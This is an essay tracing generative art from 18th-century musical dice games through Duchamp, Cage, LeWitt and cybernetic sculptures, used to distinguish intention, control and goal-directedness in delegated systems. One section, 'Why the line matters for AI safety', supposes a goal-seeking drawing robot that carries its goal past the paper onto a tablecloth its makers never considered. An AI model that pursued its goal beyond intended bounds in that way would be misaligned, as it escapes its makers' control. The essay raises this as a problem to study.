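# Tools and agents: what the history of generative art shows

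## What makes something a tool, an agent or a delegate

Generative art is art in which the artist starts a system and lets it determine part of the work without moment-to-moment control. The system can be a pair of dice, a page of written instructions, a motorised machine, a computer program or a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples). For more than a century, artists and critics have argued about whose intentions the result expresses. There is a similar argument in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some AI systems look like tools, because the goals of the person using them explain what they do. Others look more like agents, whose behaviour can be explained only by goals they pursue themselves. Both arguments are about delegated systems, meaning people, devices or programs to which someone has handed over decisions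 they would otherwise make themselves.

A pen, a die and a drawing robot are enough to show where the confusion comes from. An artist with a pen chooses each line as she draws it. An artist with a die might number six directions, throw, and draw a line in whichever direction comes up. The robot is a small wheeled machine that trails a pen across a walled-in sheet of paper. Eby (2019), in *The Machines Wave Back*, gives a rule for such a robot: when it senses a wall ahead, it generates a random digit from 0 to 9, and turns one way if the digit is below 5 and the other way if not. (As printed, both branches turn the robot right, so the digit would make no difference. Presumably one of them should be left.)

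There are three things to ask about the resulting pictures, and people often run them together:

- Whose intentions does the picture express?
- Who or what controlled each step?
- Does the device pursue a goal?

The artist who used the pen meant the picture and controlled every stroke, and the pen has no goals, so nobody needs to separate intention, control and goals in that case. The artist who used the die meant to follow a procedure, but she did not choose the direction of any line. It would be odd to conclude that the die chose the directions in pursuit of a goal. The robot makes that kind of conclusion more tempting because it moves by itself, reacts to walls and surprises its maker, although a thrown die surprises people too.

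### Giving up control

The best-known definition of generative art is based on control. Philip Galanter's *What is Generative Art?* (2003) applies the term to any art practice in which the artist uses a system that is "set into motion with some degree of autonomy" and that contributes to the finished work or produces it outright. The system can be a set of rules in ordinary language, a program, a machine or another procedure, as long as it is well defined and self-contained enough to run without the artist. The definition does not depend on the artist's reasons for using the system, the subject of the work or the technology, so a tiling pattern can qualify as easily as software.

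Galanter does not count Jackson Pollock's dripped and splashed paintings as generative art, although they look random and the paint flowed in ways that are hard to predict. Pollock applied the paint by hand, reworked it over many sessions and used no external system. All art involves some physics, so if the physics of paint were enough, every painting would be generative.

Following a rule does not by itself make a work generative either. Galanter (2016), in *Generative Art Theory*, excludes from generative art Piero Manzoni's all-white paintings and On Kawara's daily paintings of the date. "Use only white" limits what the painter may do, and "paint today's date" leaves colour and lettering open, so the painter still decides everything else from moment to moment. Tiling rules, chance operations and detailed drawing instructions do count, because they determine particular actions.

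*Decoupling Generative Art with Philip Galanter* (Bauman, 2023) illustrates the point with a picture made of one white pixel. The picture is not generative if the artist decided to work only in white, but it is if an algorithm computed the colour from the time of the work's creation and the result happened to be white. The two pictures are identical, so a viewer has to know how each was made to tell who or what controlled the making.

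Some critics objected to the word "autonomy" in the definition, saying that no machine is completely autonomous because people have to keep it running. Others said that autonomy requires free will and consciousness. Galanter replied that he meant the word as roboticists use it. They call a robot autonomous if it finds its own way with sensors and satellite positioning, without a person steering it from a console, and they do not claim that it has a mind. Generative art needs only this functional autonomy, which means running without moment-to-moment human decisions.

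I would add nothing to that as a definition of a kind of art, but it has a consequence that is easy to miss.

Galanter asks how much it matters whether an artist carries out a tiling system himself or hands it to an artisan or a robot. It hardly matters for his definition of generative art, but the artisan has goals and intentions, while the robot may have none. We therefore can't tell whether something has goals just from knowing that an artist gave up control to it.

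Control also comes in degrees. Eby reproduces a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale measures how much control people have handed over. At step 1 the human does the whole job and the computer only implements it. At step 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human time to stop the action. At step 10 the computer does the whole job if it "decides it should be done", and reports back only if it decides to. A computer could "decide" in the top steps by using a random digit, so the word doesn't imply that the machine has preferences.

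### Two kinds of autonomy

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of autonomy, which McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019) summarise in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*. Physical autonomy is like that of a living body that keeps its own temperature steady. In generative art it takes the form of self-organisation, where order arises from interactions among a system's parts with no part in charge. Intentional autonomy requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and its typical example is human free will.

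*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) describes Boids, a flocking program that is a good example of self-organisation. Each simulated bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the average velocity of nearby birds, and move towards the centre of the nearby group. The flock holds together and flows around obstacles, although no bird leads it, no rule refers to a flock, and the birds don't need to believe or want anything.

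Self-organisation is also different from Galanter's functional autonomy, though both are often called "autonomy". Roboticists often use the word for a machine's self-sufficiency at a task, while researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media) commonly use it for self-organising systems (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007). Eby's robot runs without an operator, but a programmer wrote its one rule and no new order emerges from its parts.

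McCormack and colleagues think artists value self-organising processes but often wrongly credit them with intentional autonomy. After Christie's 2018 sale of a portrait made with a neural network, they argued that "an AI created this artwork" attributes little more agency than "a word processor created a letter" would. That seems right about intention, but it seems to understate the network's control, because the network determined where the paint-like marks went, while an ordinary word processor doesn't determine what a letter says. Boden was more careful in her foreword to *Computers and Creativity* (2012), where she wrote that artists use the computer "not as a mere tool, but as a partner (or perhaps a quasi-partner)".

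Boden also treated autonomy as a matter of degree, and in 1993 she proposed three dimensions of control. A system's behaviour is more autonomous if it depends on inner mechanisms shaped by the system's past, if the system generated those mechanisms itself, and if the system can reflect on or modify them. The drawing robot ranks low on all three because it responds only to the wall in front of it, its rule came from outside, and it cannot revise the rule. A robot that learned from earlier drawings would rank higher on the first two, but it would not obviously have intentions.

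### Acting for a reason

Philosophers have usually defined an agent as a being that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces this standard conception to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On their view, a being acts intentionally when it acts for a reason, which means it has a goal and some idea of how to reach it.

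One act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without knowing it. Alerting the burglar is something the person did, even though they only intended to turn on the light. Much the same is true of the artist with the die. She intended to throw the die and draw what came up, and she made this particular zigzag without intending it. An artist can therefore have a definite intention about the procedure and a vague one, or none, about the result, so "did the artist mean this?" may have one answer for the procedure and another for the result.

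The standard theory adds that behaviour is intentional when the agent's own mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. For example, a painter might want to ruin a canvas and be so unnerved by the thought that he shakes and drops a pot of paint on it. His desire caused the damage, but he did not ruin the canvas intentionally.

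Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have the relevant mental states. Davidson thought they required language, which would rule out every animal except humans. Others require less for agency itself. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places goal-directed activity, such as that of the spider in Harry Frankfurt's example, between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. This middle level is the most useful for thinking about machines because it leaves open whether the machine believes anything.

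*Interrogating artificial agency* explains a stricter, biological view of what makes a goal a system's own. On this view, an organism's goals belong to it because they help keep it alive in its environment. A drawing robot is not alive, so its goals would not be its own unless the requirement could be restated in terms a machine could meet.

Even a delegate who clearly has intentions may not count as the author. In *On Vector Agency*, Arielli describes the case of Daniel Druet, a wax sculptor who made many of the figures in Maurizio Cattelan's installations between 1999 and 2006. Druet made many decisions about anatomy, expression and surface, but French courts rejected his claim to authorship and held that Cattelan, who had conceived the works, was their sole author. Druet's agency and his control over many of the steps did not settle whose work it was.

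### Three ways to predict a system

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how an observer might best predict what a system will do, rather than what the system has inside it. He described three strategies, or stances, for making such predictions.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its actual state and the laws of nature, for example that a branch will break when the snow comes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that this works in principle for everything, including human beings. For most complicated things, however, the calculation is hopeless. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a device will function as designed. They can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing what the bell is made of.

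Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is a chess computer. The best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent could better predict the computer's moves by asking which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning, the rules, and the computer's information about the board.

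Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer helps predict what it will do, without claiming that it really has them. He thought choosing a stance was a practical matter, so an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman can each take a different stance towards the same machine without contradicting one another. Many realists disagree with him because they think having beliefs requires the right internal states as well as successful predictions.

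The intentional stance adds very little when applied to the drawing robot. Saying that the robot "wants to stay on the paper" lets us predict that it will turn at a wall, but we can already predict that from its rule. If someone lifts the robot over the wall, it will not try to get back, although we would expect it to if it wanted to stay on the paper.

The chess computer also shows why unpredictability is poor evidence of agency. A chess program can be fully deterministic, so that anyone with a copy could run it first and know every move in advance, and its moves would still be organised around winning. Nobody can predict the throw of a die, and assuming that the die has a goal doesn't help. Arielli writes that complete predictability would make a system a deterministic mechanism rather than an agent, but also requires that an agent process information internally, and only this second requirement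 excludes the die.

Arielli is more persuasive about ordinary tools, which he calls "fossilised" agency. A hammer reflects the purposes of the blacksmith who made it and the carpenter who swings it. Explaining a tool therefore involves the goals of its makers and users, rather than goals of its own.

### Why the line matters for AI safety

Suppose someone reprograms the drawing robot to compare the sheet with an even grey, using a camera, and to draw wherever the sheet is too pale. If a visitor rubs out a patch, the robot goes back and fills it in. Describing the robot as trying to make the sheet grey now helps predict what it will do, including how it will respond to interruptions that nobody listed in advance. Eby's scale of sophistication has five levels above mere prohibitions. The robot is roughly at the fourth, where a system evaluates how good a solution is and shows a kind of goal-seeking.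 Systems at the fifth level generate their own goals.

The artist's intentions have not changed much, and the program still determines the individual lines, but the answer about goals has changed. The same robot can therefore express its maker's intentions, run without her control, and pursue a goal, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

For AI safety, the goal is the worrying part because a system may keep pursuing it in situations its makers did not foresee. If the robot's camera can see past the edge of the paper and no wall stops it, the robot may move on to the white tablecloth. This can happen without the robot being conscious or choosing its own goal, because its behaviour is organised around an outcome and its maker thought only about paper. Concern about the same problem in more capable systems motivated Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI" and the formal measures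 of goal-directedness that researchers have proposed since 2018.

But a successful prediction in familiar conditions is only a start. The grey-sheet robot might be filling pale patches in general, or it might be responding to something peculiar to that paper under that lamp. Both explanations fit everything it has done so far, but they imply different behavior with the tablecloth.

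## Chance and written instructions, 1757 to 1971

### The dice games

The German composer Johann Philipp Kirnberger published the first musical dice game, *Der allezeit fertige Polonoisen- und Menuettencomponist* ("The Ever-Ready Polonaise and Minuet Composer"), in 1757. He told readers that anyone who knew dice and numbers could compose as many pieces as they liked. His minuet table has a row for each of sixteen throws and a column for each face of a die. The player throws, reads the number in the matching cell and copies out the bar of music with that number. Sixteen throws give the two parts of a minuet, and the player closes by repeating the first part from its third bar. Kirnberger also supplied every bar on a small card, for people who didn't want to copy the music.

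According to *A Functional Taxonomy of Music Generation Systems* (2018), the musicologist Stephen Hedges counted at least twenty musical dice games dating from 1757 to 1812. Two of the best known use two dice and 176 bars, and people often confuse them. One is Maximilian Stadler's minuet game, which IMSLP's *Table pour composer des Minuets et des Trios à la infinie* lists alongside a Naples edition under Haydn's name. The other is a waltz game that came out under Mozart's name in 1793, two years after he died.

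*Mozart: Musical Game in C K. 516f* describes a leaf on which Mozart wrote groups of two-bar melodies with letters beside them, but no instructions for choosing among them. In *Mozart's Musical Dice Game*, Sauter accepts the waltzes as Mozart's but also quotes a Library of Congress catalogue card that describes the attribution as doubtful.

In the waltz game the player adds the two dice, so each throw has eleven possible results, from 2 to 12. *Musikalisches Würfelspiel*, an information sheet from the science museum Technorama, gives an example in which a first throw of ten leads to bar 98 and a second throw of six to bar 74.

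How much of the piece do the dice determine? The usual unit for this is the bit, the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. If a throw has possible results with probabilities p, its average information, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum of two dice has an entropy of about 3.27 bits. Eleven equally likely results would give log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, but there are six ways to throw a seven and only one way to throw a two, which makes the result easier to guess. Sixteen throws give about 52.4 bits, the most that the dice could contribute to any 16-bar minuet or waltz of this design. *Automatic Music Composition using Answer Set Programming* (2010) gives 1.3 × 10²⁹ possible pieces for a minuet with a trio (a contrasting middle section). A single die picks the trio's sixteen bars from a set of 96, which raises the maximum to about 94 bits.

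These figures are correct only if all eleven options for each bar are different, which is not the case in the waltz game. In the number table and score in LilyPond Wiki's *Mozart’s Musikalisches Würfelspiel*, all eleven entries for bar 8 have the same notes. Bar 16 has only two versions, one of which, number 78, comes up only on a throw of eleven. The other fourteen bars have eleven different options each.

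| Bars | Different options | Bits from the dice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 and 9–15 | 11 each | 14 × 3.274 = 45.84 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 2, with probabilities 17/18 and 1/18 | 0.31 |
| Whole waltz | 2 × 11¹⁴ pieces | 46.15 |

The corrected number of waltzes is 759,499,667,166,482. *Mozart's Melody Machine*, in Science News, gives the uncorrected 11¹⁶, about sixty times too many, though it includes a warning about the eighth column. Even the corrected count overstates the dice's influence, because choosing among 760 trillion waltzes would take 49.4 bits only if they were all equally likely, and they are not.

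The composer determines everything else. The bars typed out in Abjad's *Corpus, figure selection from*, a documentation page for a music-notation program, show how tightly each column constrains the result. All eleven options for bar 7 have the same bass line, C–D–D, which prepares the close on G in bar 8. In every option for bar 15, the bass starts on F and ends on G, which prepares the final C. The waltz therefore closes in the right key whatever the player throws. As a rough comparison, choosing each of a bar's six semiquavers from fifteen equally likely notes would take about 375 bits over sixteen bars for the melody alone.

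Those 46 bits are still enough to surprise everybody. The likeliest waltz of all, with a seven on every open bar and the common ending, comes up about once in 83 billion games. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner was right to remark, as Science News quotes him, that any waltz a player throws is "almost certainly a waltz never heard before". The composer couldn't have predicted it either, although he wrote every note. (A computer can replace the dice, and then the surprise may be repeatable: users of the music program Bol Processor get the same variations whenever they start its random-number routine from the same seed.)

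### Dropped threads and torn paper

People who played musical dice games wanted quick, pleasant music. Twentieth-century artists had other reasons for using chance, and they did not prepare all the possible outcomes in advance.

Marcel Duchamp made *3 Standard Stoppages* in Paris in 1913 and 1914. By his account he held a metre of thread straight and level, one metre above a canvas painted blue, and let it fall. He dropped three threads this way and varnished each in the curve it had landed in. Later he cut the canvases into strips, mounted them on glass and had wooden rulers made to match the curves. He then drew with the rulers, for instance in *Network of Stoppages* (1914).

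Duchamp called the work "canned chance" and a joke about the metre. He told the critic Pierre Cabanne in the 1960s that he had mainly wanted to forget the hand, meaning the trained hand that makes a line look like a particular artist's. The procedure fixes the number of threads, their length and the height from which they fall, but leaves their curves to chance. Chance had no further part once the threads had landed, and the rulers repeat the same three curves as exactly as an ordinary ruler repeats a straight line.

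The threads may not have fallen that way. Rhonda Roland Shearer and Stephen Jay Gould examined the work in the 1990s and reported in 1999 that each thread passes through the canvas and continues on the back, as if Duchamp had sewn it. They also tried dropping thread themselves and could not get such smooth curves. If they are right, Duchamp designed the curves and then claimed that chance had made them. As with the white pixel, nobody could tell this from the finished work alone.

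Hans Arp's collages raise a similar doubt. In Zurich in 1916 and 1917 he tore paper into rough squares, let them fall onto a larger sheet and, by the usual account, pasted them where they landed. He credited "the laws of chance" in some of the titles. In the best-known example, now in the Museum of Modern Art in New York, the squares lie in loose rows and hardly overlap. Dropped paper seldom lands that way, so Arp probably moved some pieces or discarded some attempts.

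Arp said that chance followed a law beyond human understanding, which people could experience only by surrendering to the unconscious. In other collages, he and Sophie Taeuber replaced scissors with a paper-cutting machine because scissors showed the life of the hand. These aims are at odds, because the machine removes the maker's personality from the edges, while surrender to the unconscious sounds like a way of reaching something deeper in the maker. If Arp did straighten the squares afterwards, he had at least a vague intention about the result, and he applied it by leaving some squares where they fell and correcting others.

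### Cage, Boulez and the coins

John Cage went further than either of them in *Music of Changes* (1951), a long piano piece whose method he explained in an essay the following year. He first fixed the proportions of the piece (3, 5, 6¾, 6¾, 5 and 3⅛) and used them for both the large sections and the phrases inside them. Then he drew up 26 charts: one for tempo, one for how many layers of music should play at once, and eight each for sounds, durations and loudness. Each chart had 64 cells to match the 64 hexagrams (figures made of six broken or unbroken lines) in the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination.

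To fill a moment of the piece, Cage tossed three coins six times, once for each line of a hexagram. He looked up the hexagram's number and wrote down the contents of the chart cell with that number. He tossed separately for the sound, its duration and its loudness. In some charts, but not all, he replaced a cell's contents after using it. The result was an ordinary written score, which the pianist David Tudor then learned.

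A hexagram made this way carries six bits, because each line is equally likely to be broken or unbroken. But half the cells in each sound chart were silences. If the 32 sounds in a chart were all different, the toss for a sound carried 3.5 bits about what a listener would hear, hardly more than a throw in the waltz game. The methods differ because the waltz's composer wrote his columns so that any option would lead smoothly to the next bar, and Cage made no such provision. A pianist cannot play some of the resulting passages as written, and in his preface Cage tells the performer to use discretion there.

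Cage wanted music "free of individual taste and memory" and of the traditions of the art. Galanter describes the aim from the listener's side, as a Zen acceptance of all sounds as having equal value. A composer who picks the sounds he likes can't give all sounds equal value, even if his tastes are broad.

The French composer Pierre Boulez, then a friend of Cage's, disliked the coins from the start. In December 1951 he wrote to Cage that they were the one part of the method he was unhappy with, and that a composer should keep chance under close control. His essay *Alea* (1957) was much harsher, although it didn't name Cage. Boulez argued that composing meant choosing and answering for the choice, and that composers who left their choices to chance were covering weak technique with a philosophy borrowed from the East. He did accept chance within limits. In his Third Piano Sonata, the pianist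 chooses among routes through music that Boulez composed, a structure closer to the dice games than to Cage's work.

Cage answered that Boulez was defending exactly what Cage wanted to give up. In his 1957 talk *Experimental Music*, he said that a composer could abandon the desire to control sound and let sounds be themselves. He also denied that he had stopped choosing, and said in a later interview that his choices lay in which questions to ask. He complained to Boulez's biographer Joan Peyser that Boulez had rejected chance in Cage's work but welcomed it once he found it in the poet Mallarmé.

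Boulez seems right that coins can't do a composer's job, but wrong that Cage had therefore left it undone, since Cage invented the 26 charts and decided that half the sounds would be silences. Cage himself made a better criticism in a 1958 lecture on indeterminacy, where he pointed out that the finished score of *Music of Changes* dictates nearly everything the pianist does. He had used chance to keep his taste out of the notes, but he hadn't given the pianist control over them. He said that the sounds' control over a human being gave the piece "the alarming aspect of a Frankenstein monster".

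### Two intentions and one author

Separating intentions about the procedure from intentions about the result makes the quarrel clearer. Cage intended to make those charts, toss those coins and keep what came up, but he did not intend any particular chord to follow another. Boulez thought a composer should intend every detail of the result, or at least each of the alternatives.

Having an intention about the procedure does not seem to be enough to make someone the author of a piece. Someone who played the waltz game in 1793 meant to throw two dice sixteen times and copy out the bars, which is as definite an intention about a procedure as Cage's. Yet hardly anyone would call the player the composer, even though the 1802 title page offers instructions "To compose without the least knowledge of Music".

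If the author is instead whoever meant the result, *Music of Changes* has no author. This rule also gives a strange answer for some waltzes that Sauter made from the dice-game bars by picking, for example, the highest-pitched options or the ones with the most notes, instead of throwing dice. Sauter meant those waltzes to come out as they did, so the rule makes Sauter their author, even though Sauter wrote none of the music. A player could in principle throw the same waltz with dice without intending that result.

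Unlike the parlour player, Cage devised the procedure and filled the charts. The composer of the waltzes wrote the bars, which Sauter did not. Authorship in these cases depends on who supplied the materials and the rules, and also on who had the power to reject a result. A player who throws eleven waltzes and keeps the best one makes a choice of up to 3.46 bits, about as much as the dice contribute to a bar. The distinction between the two intentions identifies what each person meant, but credit has to be argued on other grounds.

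### Whether the maker's intention fixes the meaning

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the literary critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They reasoned that if a poet succeeded in doing what he intended, the poem shows what that was. If he failed, the intention is not in the poem, and a critic who looks for it in letters and diaries is no longer studying the poem. For example, they thought that asking T. S. Eliot whether a line about mermaids in *Prufrock* alluded to John Donne would settle nothing about the poem.

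"The Intentional Fallacy" accepts that a designing mind causes a poem, and quotes a remark that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". It denies only that the poet's intention is the standard for judging the poem. Chance works make this division harder to maintain, because their sounds or shapes did come more or less out of a hat. Someone who hears *Music of Changes* without knowing that Cage tossed coins to compose it may search for a melodic logic that isn't there. Knowing the procedure prevents that mistake, even if nothing Cage felt about the piece is relevant.

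Roland Barthes made a broader claim in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He described a text as a tissue of quotations from many parts of a culture, which the writer mixes but does not originate. He argued that giving a text an Author closes it off, because critics can then announce that they have found its meaning, and that the quotations come together in the reader. The essay first appeared in English in a double issue of *Aspen*, a magazine that came as a box of separate items, alongside contributions by Duchamp, Cage and Sol LeWitt.

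In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels defended intention by imagining waves that wash up a beach and leave marks spelling out a poem by Wordsworth. They argued that if nobody meant the marks, the marks only look like words. This is a serious objection to the idea that meaning needs no maker, but it applies less strongly to the dice games, because Kirnberger's bars were already music before anybody threw a die. It would apply more strongly to dice that picked single letters or notes.

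In his 2008 essay *Complexism and the Role of Evolutionary Art*, Galanter replied to Barthes by putting the generative process at the centre, where modernists had put the author and postmodernists the text. This suits his definition of generative art, which concerns only how someone makes a work. A process is also more public than a state of mind, since other people can read Cage's essay and toss the coins themselves. But *3 Standard Stoppages* shows that a process can be as hard to recover from the finished object as an intention, and the artist may be the only person who saw it.

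Barthes, like Wimsatt and Beardsley, argued against the author's authority over a work's meaning. Their arguments did not address whether whatever made the choices had goals, and they do not imply that a device gains the authority the author loses. A listener may be entitled to find sadness in a waltz from the dice game even though dice have no goals.

### LeWitt's drafters

Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for other people to carry out. In *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967) he said the artist makes all the plans and decisions beforehand, so the execution is perfunctory and "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art." His reason resembled Cage's. He thought working from a preset plan was a way to avoid subjectivity. He drew his first wall drawing himself, at the Paula Cooper Gallery in New York in 1968, but soon left the drawing to others.

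By 1971 LeWitt had changed his view of execution. In *Doing Wall Drawings* he wrote that the drafter interprets the plan and makes decisions within it that the artist cannot foresee. Two people given the same words would understand them differently, and even one person following a plan twice would produce two different works. He called artist and drafter collaborators, and held that the drawing remains the artist's as long as the drafter keeps to the plan. A drafter who violates it becomes the artist of the result, which LeWitt thought would be a parody. He accepted errors, unlike violations, as part of the work.

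Galanter counts many of LeWitt's wall drawings as generative, but not scores that leave the performer free to interpret, such as Earle Brown's *December 1952*. He also says "generative art" should mean art made by non-human systems. Both points are hard to reconcile with LeWitt's statement. If the drafter only carries out a procedure, it makes little difference that the drafter is human, and the drawing fits the definition well. But if the drafter interprets, LeWitt has handed part of the work to somebody with a mind, and "functional autonomy" poorly describes that person's contribution.

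LeWitt's instructions for *Wall Drawing #118* (1971) show why interpretation is hard to avoid. The drafter places fifty points on a wall "at random", spreads them evenly over its area and joins every point to every other with 1,225 straight lines. If someone divided the wall into fifty equal patches and placed each point independently by chance, about eighteen patches would on average stay empty and others would have two or three points. If they spaced the points perfectly evenly with a ruler, the result would not look random. A human drafter has to work out what LeWitt wanted and find an arrangement that is somewhat random and somewhat even.

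LeWitt's delegation differed from that in the dice games. Kirnberger could list every possible roll, and the dice determined at most sixteen choices among six options for each minuet, about 41 bits. LeWitt could not have listed everything his drafters might do. They could misread his instructions, get tired, improve on the plan or quietly ignore it. A die, even a loaded one, can't misunderstand the rules or decide to break them. To predict what a drafter will do with an awkward doorway, it helps to take the intentional stance and ask what she believes LeWitt wanted and whether she cares.

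Like Cattelan's sculptor Druet, the drafter still does not get the credit. Under LeWitt's rule, she is a collaborator while she follows the plan and becomes the artist only if she breaks it.

How a drafter works is better evidence of her goals than the credit she receives. LeWitt's *Wall Drawing #46* (1970) calls for vertical lines, not straight and not touching, that cover the wall evenly. If her pencil drifts towards the previous line, the drafter steers it away, and if one side of the wall is getting crowded, she leaves more room on the other. In Kirnberger's dice game, by contrast, the sixth throw has the same six possible results, with the same probabilities, whatever the first five throws produced.

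## Machines with feedback and the first computer pictures, 1943 to 1971

### Purpose as error correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose in terms of error correction, as when a drafter steers her pencil away from the previous line. They meant the definition to cover machines as well as people. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

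The three authors considered only what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignored how it works inside. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, provided someone outside could detect it. Then they divided behaviour four times:

| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy? (active or passive) | A person lifting a glass | A thrown stone, a soaring bird |
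| If active, is it directed at a goal? (purposeful or random) | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| If purposeful, do signals from the goal guide it on the way? (feedback or none) | The same torpedo | A snake striking at a frog |
| If guided, does it anticipate? (predictive or not) | A cat running to where the mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

They defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful because people make them for a purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but it does not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. The torpedo is different because it changes course according to the target's position.

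Engineers used the word "feedback" in two ways. Positive feedback adds some of a device's output back to its input, as in some amplifiers. Negative feedback, the sense the authors wanted, opposes an error. *The Things We Do* illustrates it with a flush toilet, which refills to a set level in much the same way as the water clock that Ktesibios built in antiquity. As the water rises, it lifts a float that closes the valve.

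A small calculation shows why the size of the correction matters. Suppose a machine is steering towards a lamp and its heading is wrong by *e* degrees. At each step it turns back by *k* times the error, so the new error is

e′ = (1 − k) e

If the machine starts 10 degrees off and *k* is 0.5, the errors shrink towards zero as 10, 5, 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, the machine overshoots but still settles, with errors of 10, −5, 2.5 and −1.25. If *k* is 2.5, the errors are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75, so the machine swings wider each time and misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in deliberate movement.

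Like the chess computer, a torpedo can be fully deterministic and still purposeful by their definition, which concerns how its course depends on the target.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the definition was far too broad. He pointed out that even a motionless object "behaves" on this account if things around it move. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, because it reaches a definite relation in time to another event, and so would a weighted roulette wheel. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without bringing in human purposes. One could say that the torpedo's goal is to touch the ship, to explode or to sink it, since its path fits all three.

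Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the first paper. They accepted the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful and widened their scheme to include passive cases such as a compass needle. But they insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or guessing at the structure of the thing that acts. In their example, a man chased by a car can see what the car is doing whether a driver or a set of automatic controls is steering it.

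Taylor answered that purpose requires a desire and a belief, though he used both words loosely. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. In 1918 the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had noted that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the room. This supports Taylor, because no signals can come from a goal that isn't there, so something about the hunter has to explain the hunt.

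The reply seems right about the car, at least from the point of view of the man in its path. But the concession about the compass was a mistake. A displaced needle swings back towards north, overshoots and settles, much as a well-damped torpedo does, and an observer who may look only at the movement has trouble telling them apart. The original requirement that the object supply its own energy at least excluded the needle. Neither paper settles whose goal the machine pursues. The philosopher Hans Jonas later complained that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one, and a torpedo serves the purposes of a navy.

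### Sculptures that responded

Several artists built machines based on these ideas in the 1950s and 1960s. Viewers described almost all of them in terms of moods and wishes, but such descriptions explained some machines much more than others.

Nicolas Schöffer made *CYSP 1* in Paris in 1956 with help from engineers at the electronics company Philips. The name joins the first letters of "cybernetic" and "spatiodynamic". The sculpture was a steel and aluminium frame about as tall as a person, carrying sixteen pivoting plates on a motorised base. Photoelectric cells and a microphone picked up colour, brightness and sound, and an electronic unit in the base adjusted how the sculpture moved and how fast its plates turned. Schöffer said that blue, darkness and silence excited it, while red, bright light and noise calmed it. In Marseille it performed with Maurice Béjart's dancers on the roof of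 Le Corbusier's housing block.

"Excited" here means "moves faster". *CYSP 1* responded to its surroundings, but Schöffer's description gives no condition that its movements were meant to bring about. If a dancer held up a blue cloth, the sculpture sped up, but it did nothing to increase or reduce the amount of blue. The sculpture and the dancers did form a loop, since the dancers reacted to its movements and so changed what its sensors picked up next, but any aim in that loop came from the dancers.

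The English cybernetician Gordon Pask had already built a more complicated machine, *Musicolour*, which he and Robin McKinnon-Wood showed in theatres and dance halls from 1953 to 1957. A microphone turned a musician's playing into an electrical signal, which a set of filters divided by pitch, rhythm and other features. Each filter switched on a group of coloured lights when its output passed a threshold. The thresholds changed with what the musician had been playing and what the machine had already done. If the playing became repetitive, the lights responding to it stopped, and the musician had to try something new to get them back.

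Pask said that the machine got bored. This description is useful to a pianist, who can respond by varying the music, but it may not be the best explanation of the machine's behaviour. On a simple reading of the circuit, each channel becomes less responsive with use and recovers with rest, and nothing in the machine represents variety. If so, a pianist could keep the lights going all night by alternating two dull phrases, each long enough for the other's channels to recover. A machine organised around novelty would eventually stop responding to those phrases.

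It is also hard to say whether the performer or the machine controlled a *Musicolour* performance. The performer changed the machine's thresholds, and the lights changed what she played next, an exchange that an artist cannot have with a die. Pask thought of this as a game between the two that produced effects the performer could not have achieved alone.

In *Colloquy of Mobiles*, which Pask showed in London in 1968 at the exhibition *Cybernetic Serendipity*, the machines mostly responded to one another. He hung five large mobiles from the ceiling and called two male and three female. Each male had two "drives", internal quantities that built up over time. To reduce a drive, a male had to shine a beam of light at a female so that the female's mirror reflected it onto the correct sensor on the male's body. Males turned and searched with their beams, females tilted their mirrors, and a male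 that got the right reflection held its position while the drive fell. Visitors could join in with torches and hand mirrors.

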